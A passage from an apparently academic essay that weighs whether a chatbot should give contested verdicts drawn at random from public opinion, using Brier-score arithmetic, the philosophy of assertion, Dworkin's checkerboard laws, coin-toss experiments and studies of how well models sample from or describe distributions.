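| Draws a verdict from opinion | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Drawn verdicts on the council vote are right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while a chatbot that always answers yes is right 70% of the time. On the fire, drawn verdicts are right 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

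A user who knows that the verdicts are drawn at random can limit the damage by discounting them. Suppose a chatbot answers many questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and draws each verdict with the correct probability. A user who takes every verdict at face value has an average Brier score of 0.33. If she reads each yes as 67% and each no as 33%, as in the calculation about Ana's estimate, her average falls to 0.22. She would get 0.25 by ignoring the chatbot and always saying 50%, and 0.17 if it told her the probabilities. So most of the loss comes from trusting the verdicts too much, but even a user who discounts them does worse than she would with the probabilities.

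None of this applies to the question of whether the town *should* ban fireworks. The formulas require an outcome x, and no later event will show whether the answer was yes. Someone who believes in moral facts can still have a credence about the ban, but nobody can score it. The formulas can be used if x is a randomly chosen resident's answer, but then they measure how well the chatbot describes opinion in the town. Many disputes include questions that events can settle, such as whether a ban would reduce injuries. A chatbot could state a credence on those even if it gave only the share of people who hold each view on the rest.

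### Whether a drawn verdict is an assertion

People learn from one another largely through assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines as claiming that something is the case. Philosophers disagree about what this involves. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that a speaker must commit herself to the truth of what she says by explicitly presenting it as true. "Yes, a rocket started the fire" has the right form, but the commitment is harder to find, because the same procedure would have produced a no three times in ten on the same evidence. If Ana objects and then asks again in a new conversation, the chatbot may agree with her only because the new draw gave a different answer.

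Other accounts define assertion by the rules that govern it. The best-known rule is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which Kvanvig describes in *Norms of Assertion* as forbidding people to say what they don't know to be true. On this view a drawn yes can be an assertion, but a defective one. Even if a rocket did start the fire, the chatbot was right only by luck, which isn't knowledge. The norm is controversial, and Kvanvig adds that all sides allow exceptions, for instance when a life is at stake. A defender of drawn verdicts could argue that fairness between opposing views justifies another exception, but would have to explain why stating the share of people who hold each view isn't fair enough.

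It is also unclear whether chatbots can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject two common ways round the problem: treating the chatbot as a spokesperson for somebody else, and treating its assertions as a useful fiction. They instead propose a category of "proto-assertion", based on how the capacity to assert develops. A chatbot giving a drawn verdict is not normally a spokesperson for one resident, because the draw normally selects an answer rather than a person, so there is no resident whom Ana could ask for reasons.

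*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) shifts the argument from the speaker to the listener. It grants that a language model may lack the intentions that assertion requires, and calls the model's output "quasi-assertion". But it argues that this doesn't by itself show that people learn differently from a model's words than from each other's. One of its examples is an airport announcement, which seems to serve the same purpose whether an employee or a computer makes it.

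Passengers can learn their gate from a computer's announcement because the announcement depends on where the plane is. If the computer picked a gate at random, in proportion to passengers' guesses, the announcement would sound the same, but nobody could learn the gate from it, even when it was correct. A drawn verdict on the boathouse fire has the same defect, whether or not it counts as an assertion. An ordinary chatbot also samples its words, but a user can still learn from its answer if the evidence strongly affects which answer it is likely to give.

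### What disclosure changes

Disclosing the draw answers the charge of deception. If the chatbot tells Ana that it picked its answer at random from local opinion, she has no reason to mistake it for considered advice. How disclosure affects the verdict's usefulness depends on how much the chatbot tells her.

The chatbot might reveal only that it made a draw: "Yes. I chose this answer at random from the views of people in your town." Ana can then no longer take the yes as a judgement, and as a poll it gives her only the 0.28 bits already calculated. She doesn't know whether 2% or 60% of residents held the alternative view.

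If the chatbot also gives the odds, it must say something like "70% of residents favour a ban and 30% oppose it, and my random pick is yes." The pick's probability depends only on the stated share, s, so once Ana knows s, she learns nothing more from the pick about the town or the merits of the ban. The developer could delete the verdict without losing information. Ana might still want the chatbot to choose at random for her, but that is a reason to offer her a draw when she asks for one.

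The odds also need a label, because "I am 70% yes on this" could mean that 70% of people say yes or that the chatbot is 70% confident the answer is yes. In the boathouse fire case, a reader who mistook the share of people for the chatbot's confidence would think the rocket explanation more than three times as likely as the evidence suggests. The odds must also be accurate. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that models can state a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it, so a disclosure could report the town's opinions correctly but misstate how often the chatbot gives each answer.

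A general notice in the terms of service would be weaker than either form of disclosure. It might protect the developer against a complaint, but it would warn Ana only if she remembered it when she read the "yes". Ben, who sees only her screenshot, would have no warning.

### Asking again until the wanted answer appears

A user who dislikes a drawn verdict can ask again. If a share s of the population holds the view she wants and each reply is an independent draw, the probability that it appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Rarer views take more tries on average, but a short program can repeat the question automatically.

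| Share holding the view | Chance of seeing it within 5 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Asking repeatedly also weakens the little evidence a draw provides. Suppose Ben shows Ana a reply that opposes the ban. If he asked once, the reply should lower her estimate of support from 0.50 to 0.33. If he was prepared to ask up to five times and show her any no he got, he would have had one to show with probability 1 − s⁵, and her estimate should fall only to 0.43. If he would have kept asking until he got a no, the reply shows only that somebody opposes the ban. Ana usually can't tell which Ben did. Supporters and opponents can both collect genuine replies from the same chatbot and publish the ones they like.

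An honest user can estimate the odds of each answer by asking repeatedly and counting every reply. But if the AI stated the share of the public that holds each view, she would have the number at once, and a person with an agenda would get nothing new to quote by asking again.

Existing chatbots are not designed to draw their answers from public opinion, and how well re-asking works on them varies by model and task. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task across five runs, even at a temperature of 0.2, but were highly consistent at mathematics. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, both now old, almost always repeated their moral verdicts. On a scale from 0 (verdicts never vary) to 1 (verdicts are spread evenly), they averaged 0.043 and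 0.055. Altering the scenario sometimes reversed a verdict, more often where the model had already given different verdicts between runs. So a user who gets the same unwelcome answer five times may be more likely to get a different one by rewording the question than by asking it again.

### Whether worded confidence matches the variation

Ana would not need a disclosure or repeated queries if the chatbot's wording showed how likely it was to answer differently. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes this standard and calls it faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

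Yona and colleagues developed the idea for factual questions and set contested claims aside. Applied to the fireworks ban, it would require the chatbot to hedge a drawn yes, and to hedge a drawn no much more. But "I'm not sure" suggests that the speaker lacks knowledge, whereas the chatbot's answer varies because residents disagree. Yona and colleagues point out that a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks a fact, or because the values at stake are unclear, and that the wording should reflect which it is. To hedge a drawn verdict with full faithfulness, the chatbot would have to say that its answer varies because opinion is split 70/30, which again means stating the share.

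Models have done badly on this standard even for factual questions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. For each reply, it sampled 20 more and used the proportion consistent with each claim in the original as the model's internal confidence in that claim. A second model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. A reply's faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers. The overall score gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

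Without special instructions, the 16 models had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54. They sounded almost completely certain even when their resampled answers disagreed. Prompts that encouraged them to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. By this measure, a chatbot that drew its verdict on the ban at random and stated it flatly would score 0.7 for each yes and 0.3 for each no, so its minority answers would be worded most misleadingly.

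A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, in which case regular users could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they averaged how consistent a model's answers were when it used that phrase. For GPT-5, this average predicted the consistency of new answers with an error of 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its phrases all corresponded to nearly the same level of consistency, which made them less informative to a reader. A user who learned what "probably" meant in a model's history answers couldn't rely on that meaning in its answers on other subjects.

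Long reasoning before the answer has not solved the problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) restarted models partway through their reasoning, ten times at each step they checked, and counted how often the next step came out the same. The decisiveness of the wording barely correlated with this consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.16 for single steps and 0.10 for whole chains of reasoning. Its correlation with a measure based on token probabilities was much stronger, at 0.63 for whole chains, so the result depends on how one defines a model's internal confidence. Resampling is the relevant measure of whether Ana and Ben will agree. Training a small Qwen model on reasoning examples cut the decisiveness of its wording on graduate-level science questions from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of its internal confidence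 stayed above 0.9.

Asking for a number instead of a phrase removes one source of confusion. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do, so a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may think it rarer than the model's own estimate implies. But the numbers can also mislead. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers. On individual questions the average correlation was only 0.135. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate four mutually exclusive options, whose probabilities should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged from about 198%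 to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as a user's.

These results weaken the case for stated credences as well as for drawn verdicts, because the Brier advantage belongs to a speaker who states the right probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities capable models give still help predict their later choices, even though those choices don't follow exactly from the probabilities and the decision rule in the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen models and found that slightly different prompts produced confidence scores that barely correlated. Agreement among repeated answers was about twice as good as those scores at distinguishing questions the model was likely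 to get right from those it wasn't.

Developers can train models to express their uncertainty more faithfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on replies whose hedges match how often its sampled answers agree. The matching uses psychologists' data on the probabilities people attach to each phrase. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes giving extra weight in training to replies on which the model judged its own performance accurately.

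A simpler method is to have the system re-ask the question itself before it replies. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise in one reply all the answers they might give to a factual question. The summaries were no more faithful overall than a single ordinary answer, and reasoning models did no better. On 36% of the questions, one large model listed several possibilities although its sampled answers agreed on one. When the researchers drew 10 or 20 answers and had the model summarise those, nearly every model improved. Drawing 20 answers took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a single answer. A chatbot built to draw from public opinion could use the same method on the fireworks ban and tell both Ana and Ben that about 14 of its 20 answers favoured it.

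## Arguments about fairness and coherence, and experiments on attitudes to chance

Telling Ana what share of the public holds a view informs her more than giving her a verdict drawn at random, so a defender of the draw needs a reason other than information. The obvious one is fairness. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, described "lottery voting", which applies random dictatorship to elections by drawing one ballot in each district. A party with a tenth of the vote in every district wins nothing under majority rule, but lottery voting would give it about a tenth of the seats. Amar had in mind groups such as libertarians and socialists, whom lawyers rarely think of as victims of majority rule. Lottery voting would help them without requiring judges to decide which minorities deserve special protection.

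A chatbot that draws its verdict on a town's fireworks ban at random from public opinion gives opponents a share of the replies in proportion to their numbers, so the developer doesn't have to decide which dissenting views to include. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that lottery voting is democratic and egalitarian, though not majoritarian, because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome. Similarly, once someone has decided whose opinions count, the staff who write the chatbot's guidelines have no more say over its verdict than any resident of the town.

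The draw also helps prevent opinion from narrowing. Suppose a random fifth of the town consults the chatbot each year and adopts its answer. If the answer is always yes, opposition to the ban shrinks by a fifth a year, from 30% to about 10% after five years and 3% after ten. If each answer is drawn from current opinion, the chatbot converts roughly as many supporters as opponents, and opposition stays near 30%. Real users are less obedient, but even a weak influence could add up if one system advised nearly everyone.

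By the same arithmetic, if 70% of residents wrongly blame a rocket for the boathouse fire, a chatbot that draws its verdicts at random from their opinions will keep about 70% of them wrong. An Overton-pluralistic reply, which sets out both sides, would also avoid pushing the town towards one view, and it would give the better argument a chance to persuade people. The comparison with elections has another weakness. Legislators chosen by lot meet and argue, so a minority's few members can put its case to everyone else. The chatbot's replies are varied as a whole, but Ana sees only a yes and Ben only a no.

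Giving everyone who asks the same odds supports a random draw less than it seems to. According to Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that a weighted lottery is a substitute when the good can't be divided. For example, two patients with equal claims to one kidney should each have a 50% chance of getting it. But a chatbot can give everyone the same answer, so there is nothing to ration. Broome also says, in a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, that candidates who all get the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, however small the amount. On that view, a chatbot that answers yes to everyone is as fair to them as one that gives each person a 70% chance of a yes.

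Broome's theory fits better if the claims belong to the residents whose opinions compete for a single verdict. But the verdict is scarce only because the developer decided that a reply should contain just one. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also object that the weights fairness would require are almost impossible to calculate. A head count avoids the calculation by assuming that every resident's claim is equally strong, an assumption Ratto and colleagues reject.

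### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a similar way of dividing up a moral dispute in his 1986 book *Law's Empire*. Peters describes the main example in *Foolish Consistency*. In it, half the population believes that abortion is always wrong, and half believes that women should always be free to have one. Congress bans abortion for women born in even-numbered years and permits it for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin called such a law a checkerboard statute. He expected nearly everyone to find it offensive and wanted to know why.

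Dworkin ruled out the obvious explanations for why people object to such compromises. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) reports his view that fairness in politics means giving each group a roughly equal share of control over decisions. The compromise meets that standard because it accurately mirrors divided opinion. Justice doesn't clearly forbid it either, because each side expects fewer wrongs under the compromise than under a victory for its opponents. Similarly, someone who can save only some of a tyrant's prisoners should not leave them all to be tortured, even if luck decides which ones go free. Dworkin also doubted that people object because legislators would be voting for something they believe to be wrong. He thought people would still object if a computer had worked out the compromise from opinion polls, which is close to what a chatbot does when it draws its verdicts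 from a survey.

Dworkin concluded that people must care about a further value, which he called integrity. It requires a government to act on a single coherent set of principles towards all its citizens, even when they disagree about which principles are right. The checkerboard law fails this test because the state must accept a woman's right to choose in order to justify half of the law and deny it in order to justify the other half. Dworkin compared integrity to Neptune, which astronomers inferred from the movements of other planets before anyone had seen it.

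A chatbot that supports the ban when Ana asks and opposes it when Ben asks looks much like the abortion law that depends on year of birth, except that it uses a random number. Whether that is an improvement depends on what counts as treating people alike. Peters mentions a version of the law in which every woman who wants an abortion has a 50% chance of getting permission. This law treats all women alike if the treatment is the chance, but not if it is the permission or refusal. Ana and Ben likewise have the same chance of each answer, but they asked for an answer and got different ones.

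Several critics agree that checkerboard laws are wrong but deny that integrity explains why. Marmor (2004) argues in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* that the abortion law is bad simply because there is no good reason to distinguish between women by their birthdays. A law may draw an arbitrary line when there is good reason to have one somewhere, as with the birth date that determines who can vote in the next election. Marmor also doubts that integrity is an ideal. He argues that where people reasonably disagree about morality, a liberal state should avoid enacting any one group's complete moral outlook, so it has no reason to make its laws as morally coherent as possible.

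Westmoreland thinks ordinary justice is enough to condemn the checkerboard law. Dworkin could say that justice permits the law only if he treated injustice as a quantity to minimise, and a state that reasoned this way would sometimes have to convict an innocent person to prevent a larger number of wrongs. Such a state could also adopt minimising injustice as its single principle, and the checkerboard law would then satisfy integrity. A developer could likewise adopt "every view gets its share" as the chatbot's one principle, and the chatbot would then be entirely principled even when it gave Ana and Ben opposite verdicts.

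Peters adds that the law treats every woman unjustly, including those it allows to have an abortion, because it decides each case by an irrelevant fact. By the same reasoning, a random draw is a poor way to answer Ana, even if it gives a yes and yes is the right answer.

The critics' objection to drawn verdicts is stronger than Dworkin's because it doesn't depend on a theory of how governments should speak. It assumes only that there should be a good reason for giving different answers to two people in the same position. A defender can point to the variety of opinion and the limit on the developer's influence. These are reasons for the replies to be mixed overall, but not for Ben in particular to get a no.

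### From coercive law to advice

Dworkin's own argument applies less well to advice. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, explains that Dworkin took the term "integrity" from personal morality, where people admire someone who sticks to her principles even if they disagree with them. But his case for integrity in politics was about the use of force. In outline, he argued that a state may coerce people only if they have an obligation to obey it, which they have only if they belong to a genuine community, and that a genuine community must apply the principles behind its past decisions to new cases. Waldron finds gaps in this argument and notes that Dworkin said less and less about it in later years. Even if the argument succeeds, Ana can't base a complaint on it, because the chatbot doesn't coerce her. She can ignore its yes or ask a friend.

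The personal ideal applies more directly. A financial adviser who tossed a coin and told one client to sell her house and another, in the same position, to keep hers would be acting capriciously, even though neither client had to follow the advice. A newspaper that prints letters for and against the fireworks ban is not capricious, because readers know the letters express their writers' opinions. The chatbot is more like the adviser because it gives a randomly drawn verdict as its own answer, though labelling the verdict as one resident's view would make it more like the newspaper.

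Advice can also turn into coercion when officials rely on it. If the town council used the chatbot to decide who may hold a fireworks display, applicants with identical plans would get opposite decisions, and the checkerboard objection would apply in full. *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2022) cites a US Supreme Court ruling as making random devices illegal in administrative decisions, however hard it is to find a rationale. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day sentence. The judge received a formal censure, although critics objected to the method, not the sentence.

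### Three consistent people and an inconsistent chatbot

Integrity concerns what a system tells different people. Independent draws can also make it contradict itself to one person, as with the total ban and the midnight ban. The problem can be worse when the questions are logically linked. Let P be the claim that a ban would make the town safer, and Q the claim that it would be fair to shopkeepers. Three residents, each with consistent views, answer as follows.

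| | P: safer? | Q: fair to shopkeepers? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | yes | yes | yes |
| Dan | yes | no | no |
| Elsie | no | yes | no |
| Chance of a drawn yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the chatbot draws each answer independently. The probability that it accepts both P and Q but denies "both" is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. The probability that it rejects at least one of P and Q but affirms "both" is (1 − 4/9) × 1/3 = 5/27. It therefore contradicts itself with probability 13/27, although none of the three residents does.

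Following the majority is even worse in this case. Two of the three residents accept P, two accept Q, and two deny "both", so a chatbot that gave the majority's answer to each question would always contradict itself. The shares of residents who accept each claim (67%, 67% and 33%) are consistent with one another, so the chatbot can report them without special precautions.

A developer can avoid the contradiction by drawing one respondent for the whole conversation instead of a new one for each answer. Each answer still has the correct odds of being chosen. If the draw selects Dan, Ana hears that the ban would make the town safer but would be unfair to shopkeepers.

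The protection lasts only as long as the conversation. If Ana asks about P and Q today and about "both" tomorrow, the system will draw a new respondent. One resident in three accepts both claims, so the chance of a contradiction is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 12 in 27, hardly an improvement. Storing the respondent with Ana's account would prevent such contradictions for her, but she and Ben could still get opposite answers.

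Real respondents also contradict themselves, so a model that copied one faithfully would too. No survey covers everything a user might ask, so the model would have to guess the respondent's views on most follow-up questions, with no recorded answers to check the guesses against. Consistent views can also be false, since Carla, Dan and Elsie each hold consistent views and at least one of them is wrong about whether the ban would make the town safer.

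### Experiments on tossing a coin

A defender of the draw might expect people to accept a random choice once they agree that neither side has the better argument. Keren and Teigen tested this in ten experiments, mostly with students at Dutch universities. In their main scenario, a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man need intensive care after a car crash, but the hospital has only one free unit. One doctor would save the woman because the man caused the crash. A second would save the man because he has longer to live, and a third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

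One group of students judged whether either argument was stronger, and 59% judged them equal. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin, and only 17% chose the coin. The table compares this result with four variations.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| The same, with students asked what was fairest | 76% | 36% |
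| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether two friends go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap was statistically significant only in the three medical versions. Different students answered the two questions, so the figures don't show how many individuals would both call the arguments equal and refuse the coin.

Keren and Teigen then tried to make the coin more acceptable. Softening the outcome had no effect, as 29% chose the coin when the loser of the toss would get an older unit with a 40% chance of survival, compared with 31% when the loser would get no unit. Stressing that the two doctors were deadlocked raised support from 23% to 48%. Support stayed below half even though 72% of the students who judged the arguments thought them equally strong.

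Participants called the coin fair mainly in comparison with other random methods, although the paper's subtitle describes coin tosses as "Inappropriate but fair". After reading that the doctors would choose at random, 39% ranked the coin as the fairest of four methods, ahead of drawing names, picking a room number and asking a nurse to decide. Students who rated the toss by itself gave it an average of 2.8 out of 10 for fairness. The average was 3.5 when the patients were two middle-aged women and no argument favoured either. It reached 5.3 for the two women only when students had already rated the other scenario and could compare the two.

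Keren and Teigen explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of fairness. A coin toss gives both patients the same chance, but people also expect a decision to be based on reasons, and a coin toss is not. Keren and Teigen also mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two treatments for one cancer patient. Participants strongly disliked this as well, although there was no second patient to be fair to. This scenario is the closest of theirs to asking for advice, but they give no figures for it.

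Two of the results offer some support for drawn verdicts. Students rated tossing a coin to decide which of two patients got a kidney at 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, but at 5.5 when one was the doctor's distant relative. People who suspect a developer of political bias might similarly prefer a draw to the developer's own verdict, though 5.5 is a middling score. Keren and Teigen also cite an earlier study in which people imagined deciding which of two sisters would inherit a piano. In that study, 63% preferred to have someone else toss a coin, and 29% to decide for themselves.

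Wording also made a large difference. In the intensive care scenario, 30% chose to "toss a coin", 67% chose to "use a random device" and 78% chose to give the patients "an equal chance". Users may therefore approve when a developer promises every view a fair chance, but stop approving when they see a particular verdict and learn how the system chose it.

### Which random procedures people prefer

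People's choices about their own money show a milder dislike of chance. Bouacida and Foucart ran an experiment with 1,324 paid online workers, in which half of each group would receive an extra $1.60. Participants voted on whether a lottery or another procedure should decide who got it. When the alternative was a game of rock-paper-scissors or a contest to guess which paintings one of the researchers preferred, 61% voted against the lottery. Those contests appeared to reward merit, but participants' beliefs about how well they would do did not correlate with their results. When the alternative was an opaque algorithm that did not appear to reward merit, only 43% voted against the lottery.

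Bouacida and Foucart borrow the phrase "rituals of reason" from the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought people would rather go through the motions of reasoning than admit that reason cannot settle a question. A chatbot can easily perform this ritual by writing a fluent argument for whichever answer is drawn. Users may accept the answer more readily because of the argument, although it played no part in the selection.

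People can also see one random procedure as fairer than another that gives the same odds. In *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein surveyed 677 people from 58 countries who had studied or were studying game theory. They described two ways for a class to choose an exam date by random dictatorship. The class could pick a student at random to choose the date, or every student could write down a choice and the class could draw one note. The second method seemed fairer to 52%, the first to 5%, and 43% saw no difference. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people like to take an active part. A chatbot that draws from a survey resembles the second method for residents who answered the survey, but most of its users will not have answered it.

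It also matters who makes the draw. In another of Eliaz and Rubinstein's questions, a mother can give a kidney to only one of her twins, and a coin toss decides which. 31% of respondents thought it fairer for the doctor to toss the coin, 10% thought it fairer for the mother to do it, and 58% thought the two equally fair. They suggest that this is because the mother would feel responsible for the result.

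*Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair* (Young, 2025) reports on 11 studies of almost 6,000 Americans by Rémy Furrer and colleagues. In the first two, the winner of a toss got a snack for every correct answer in a learning task, while the loser had to put a hand in ice water for every wrong one. Across nine of the studies, losers judged the toss and its outcome less fair if the other person had flipped the coin than if they had flipped it themselves. They were also less happy and liked the other person less. Explaining that chance had determined who would flip the coin made no difference. In a final study, losers who gave a reasoned response judged the toss less harshly than those who gave their gut reaction.

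A user who dislikes a randomly drawn answer is in the position of someone who lost a coin flip that another person made. Letting users start the draw might make it seem fairer, but the answer would be no better supported.

### What allocation shows about answers

These experiments differ from a chatbot's answers in ways that could make drawn verdicts either more or less acceptable. A doctor with one free unit must turn somebody away whatever method she chooses, which is the strongest justification for tossing a coin. That justification doesn't apply to a chatbot, because it can give everyone the same reply. Also, if a coin toss gives the unit to the woman, nobody concludes that she deserved it more, whereas a chatbot's yes appears to be a judgement on the ban. People who accept a coin toss to decide who goes first may therefore still reject a randomly drawn answer about what to believe.

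However, unlike a patient who loses a kidney, a user can ignore an answer. Many contested questions are less serious than the medical scenarios, and the students were fairly relaxed about using a coin to choose between a play and a concert. The participants also knew about the coin. Users who don't know that an answer was drawn at random can't object to the method, so their satisfaction would not show that they accept it.

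The medical scenarios show that many people can regard a question as evenly balanced and still refuse to settle it at random. A developer therefore cannot assume that users will accept a random answer just because the question is contested. A random draw is harder to justify for the fireworks ban than for the hospital, because nobody has established that the arguments about the ban are evenly balanced. A user who thinks one side has a much stronger case has even less reason to accept a random answer.

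## Measurements of models: describing a distribution and drawing from it

The arguments so far assume a chatbot whose replies match the town's 70/30 split on fireworks. Telling a language model to behave this way usually fails. Many models can report fairly accurately how a population divides on a question, but when asked repeatedly for a single answer, they give the same one nearly every time.

### Three ways to read a distribution

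A researcher can measure how a model distributes its answers to a survey question with options A to D by reading the next-token probabilities. She gives the model the question and looks up the probability of each letter before the model writes anything. These are the odds of each reply if the model answers with a single letter at a temperature of 1. The method is quick, but models tend to favour certain letters or positions regardless of what the options mean, and some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

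She can instead collect answers and count them. If she sends a separate request for each answer, the model can't see its earlier answers, just as when Ana and Ben ask. If she asks for 30 answers in one reply, the model writes a string of letters starting with, say, ABBDA, and can balance later letters against earlier ones.

She can also ask the model to write out the distribution, for example "A 25%, B 20%, C 45%, D 10%". Researchers call this verbalizing the distribution, and each percentage is a stated share.

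Researchers usually score any of these against a survey by computing the total variation distance for each question and averaging the results. Some use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far responses are misplaced along the scale. On a five-point scale, if a model wrongly moves 10% of respondents one step, from "agree" to "strongly agree", both distances are 0.1. If it moves them three steps, to "strongly disagree", the total variation distance is still 0.1 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.3.

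### The biased coin and the first survey tests

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) first reported that models describe opinion better than they sample it. Its first test used a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so the model needed no outside knowledge. The next-token probability of heads should have matched the stated figure, but it was often far off. The results were much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the odds.

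The next tests used real opinions, with questions from American and international surveys and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the human answers.

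| Model | Distribution written out | 30 answers in one reply | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The next-token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which would have produced a distance of 0.363. The distances in the middle column are slightly too high because 30 answers are a small sample, and even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. Adjusting the temperature afterward cut GPT-4's next-token distance to 0.273 but lowered Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

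The written distributions were better than the alternatives but still not very good. On the American survey questions and the books, GPT-4 scored 0.204, while people guessing the same groups' answers scored 0.250. Meister and colleagues regard the human score as a weak standard, since people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

### One answer in 200 requests

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. The instruction affected only which answer the model always gave.

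With no instruction about odds, GPT-4o's next-token probabilities favoured A over B by about 665 to 1. With the instruction to answer 70/30, the ratio rose to about 2.5 million to 1. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum OpenAI allows developers to set, would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, on five targets. Some told the model about its bias, and one gave it 20 examples of correct behaviour. The plain request missed the targets by 0.52 on average, and the best of the other prompts missed by 0.43. One prompt told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The model followed the rule every time, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

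Two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one reply, one as a list of 20 answers and the other as probabilities that ordinary software then drew from. Both missed the targets by only 0.03. A perfect sampler making 200 draws would miss them by about 0.04 on average, so neither prompt had any measurable error.

The 20-item list works because the model composes it to have the right proportions. When Jang and colleagues asked for the list ten times, the answers came in almost the same order each time. If a developer had the chatbot write such a list for every user and gave each user the first item, nearly all users would get the same verdict. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with lists of random numbers, whose first and second entries did not follow the requested distribution across repeated runs. GPT-4o's lists were close to the target at 20 items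 and reasonable at five, but a list of one item was as bad as an ordinary answer.

### From coins to survey answers

The same thing happens with public opinion. Social scientists who use models in place of survey respondents usually give the model a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and ask how that person would answer. They repeat this with many personas and pool the answers. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each of their 100 personas had a race, sex, age, education, income and political party.

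They first checked whether a persona's answers varied, as the answers of real people with the same description would. They gave GPT-4o 100 persona-question pairs, 50 times each. For 57 pairs the answer never changed, and for 80 the same answer came up more than 90% of the time.

The pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48). Asking the model once for the distribution, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Describing the distribution was still more accurate than pooling on the 25 questions the model described worst (0.34 compared with 0.49), so its advantage was not limited to questions where the model was well informed.

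Rewording the prompt did make the pooled answers vary. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options, rephrased the question and moved the persona to a different part of the prompt, choosing a combination at random for each request. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. So if Ana and Ben get different verdicts from an ordinary chatbot, the cause may be that they phrased the question differently. In that case, the frequency of each verdict depends on how users write. Chatbots in everyday use contradict themselves on some questions, but this isn't evidence that their answers follow a population's opinions.

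### Tests on newer models

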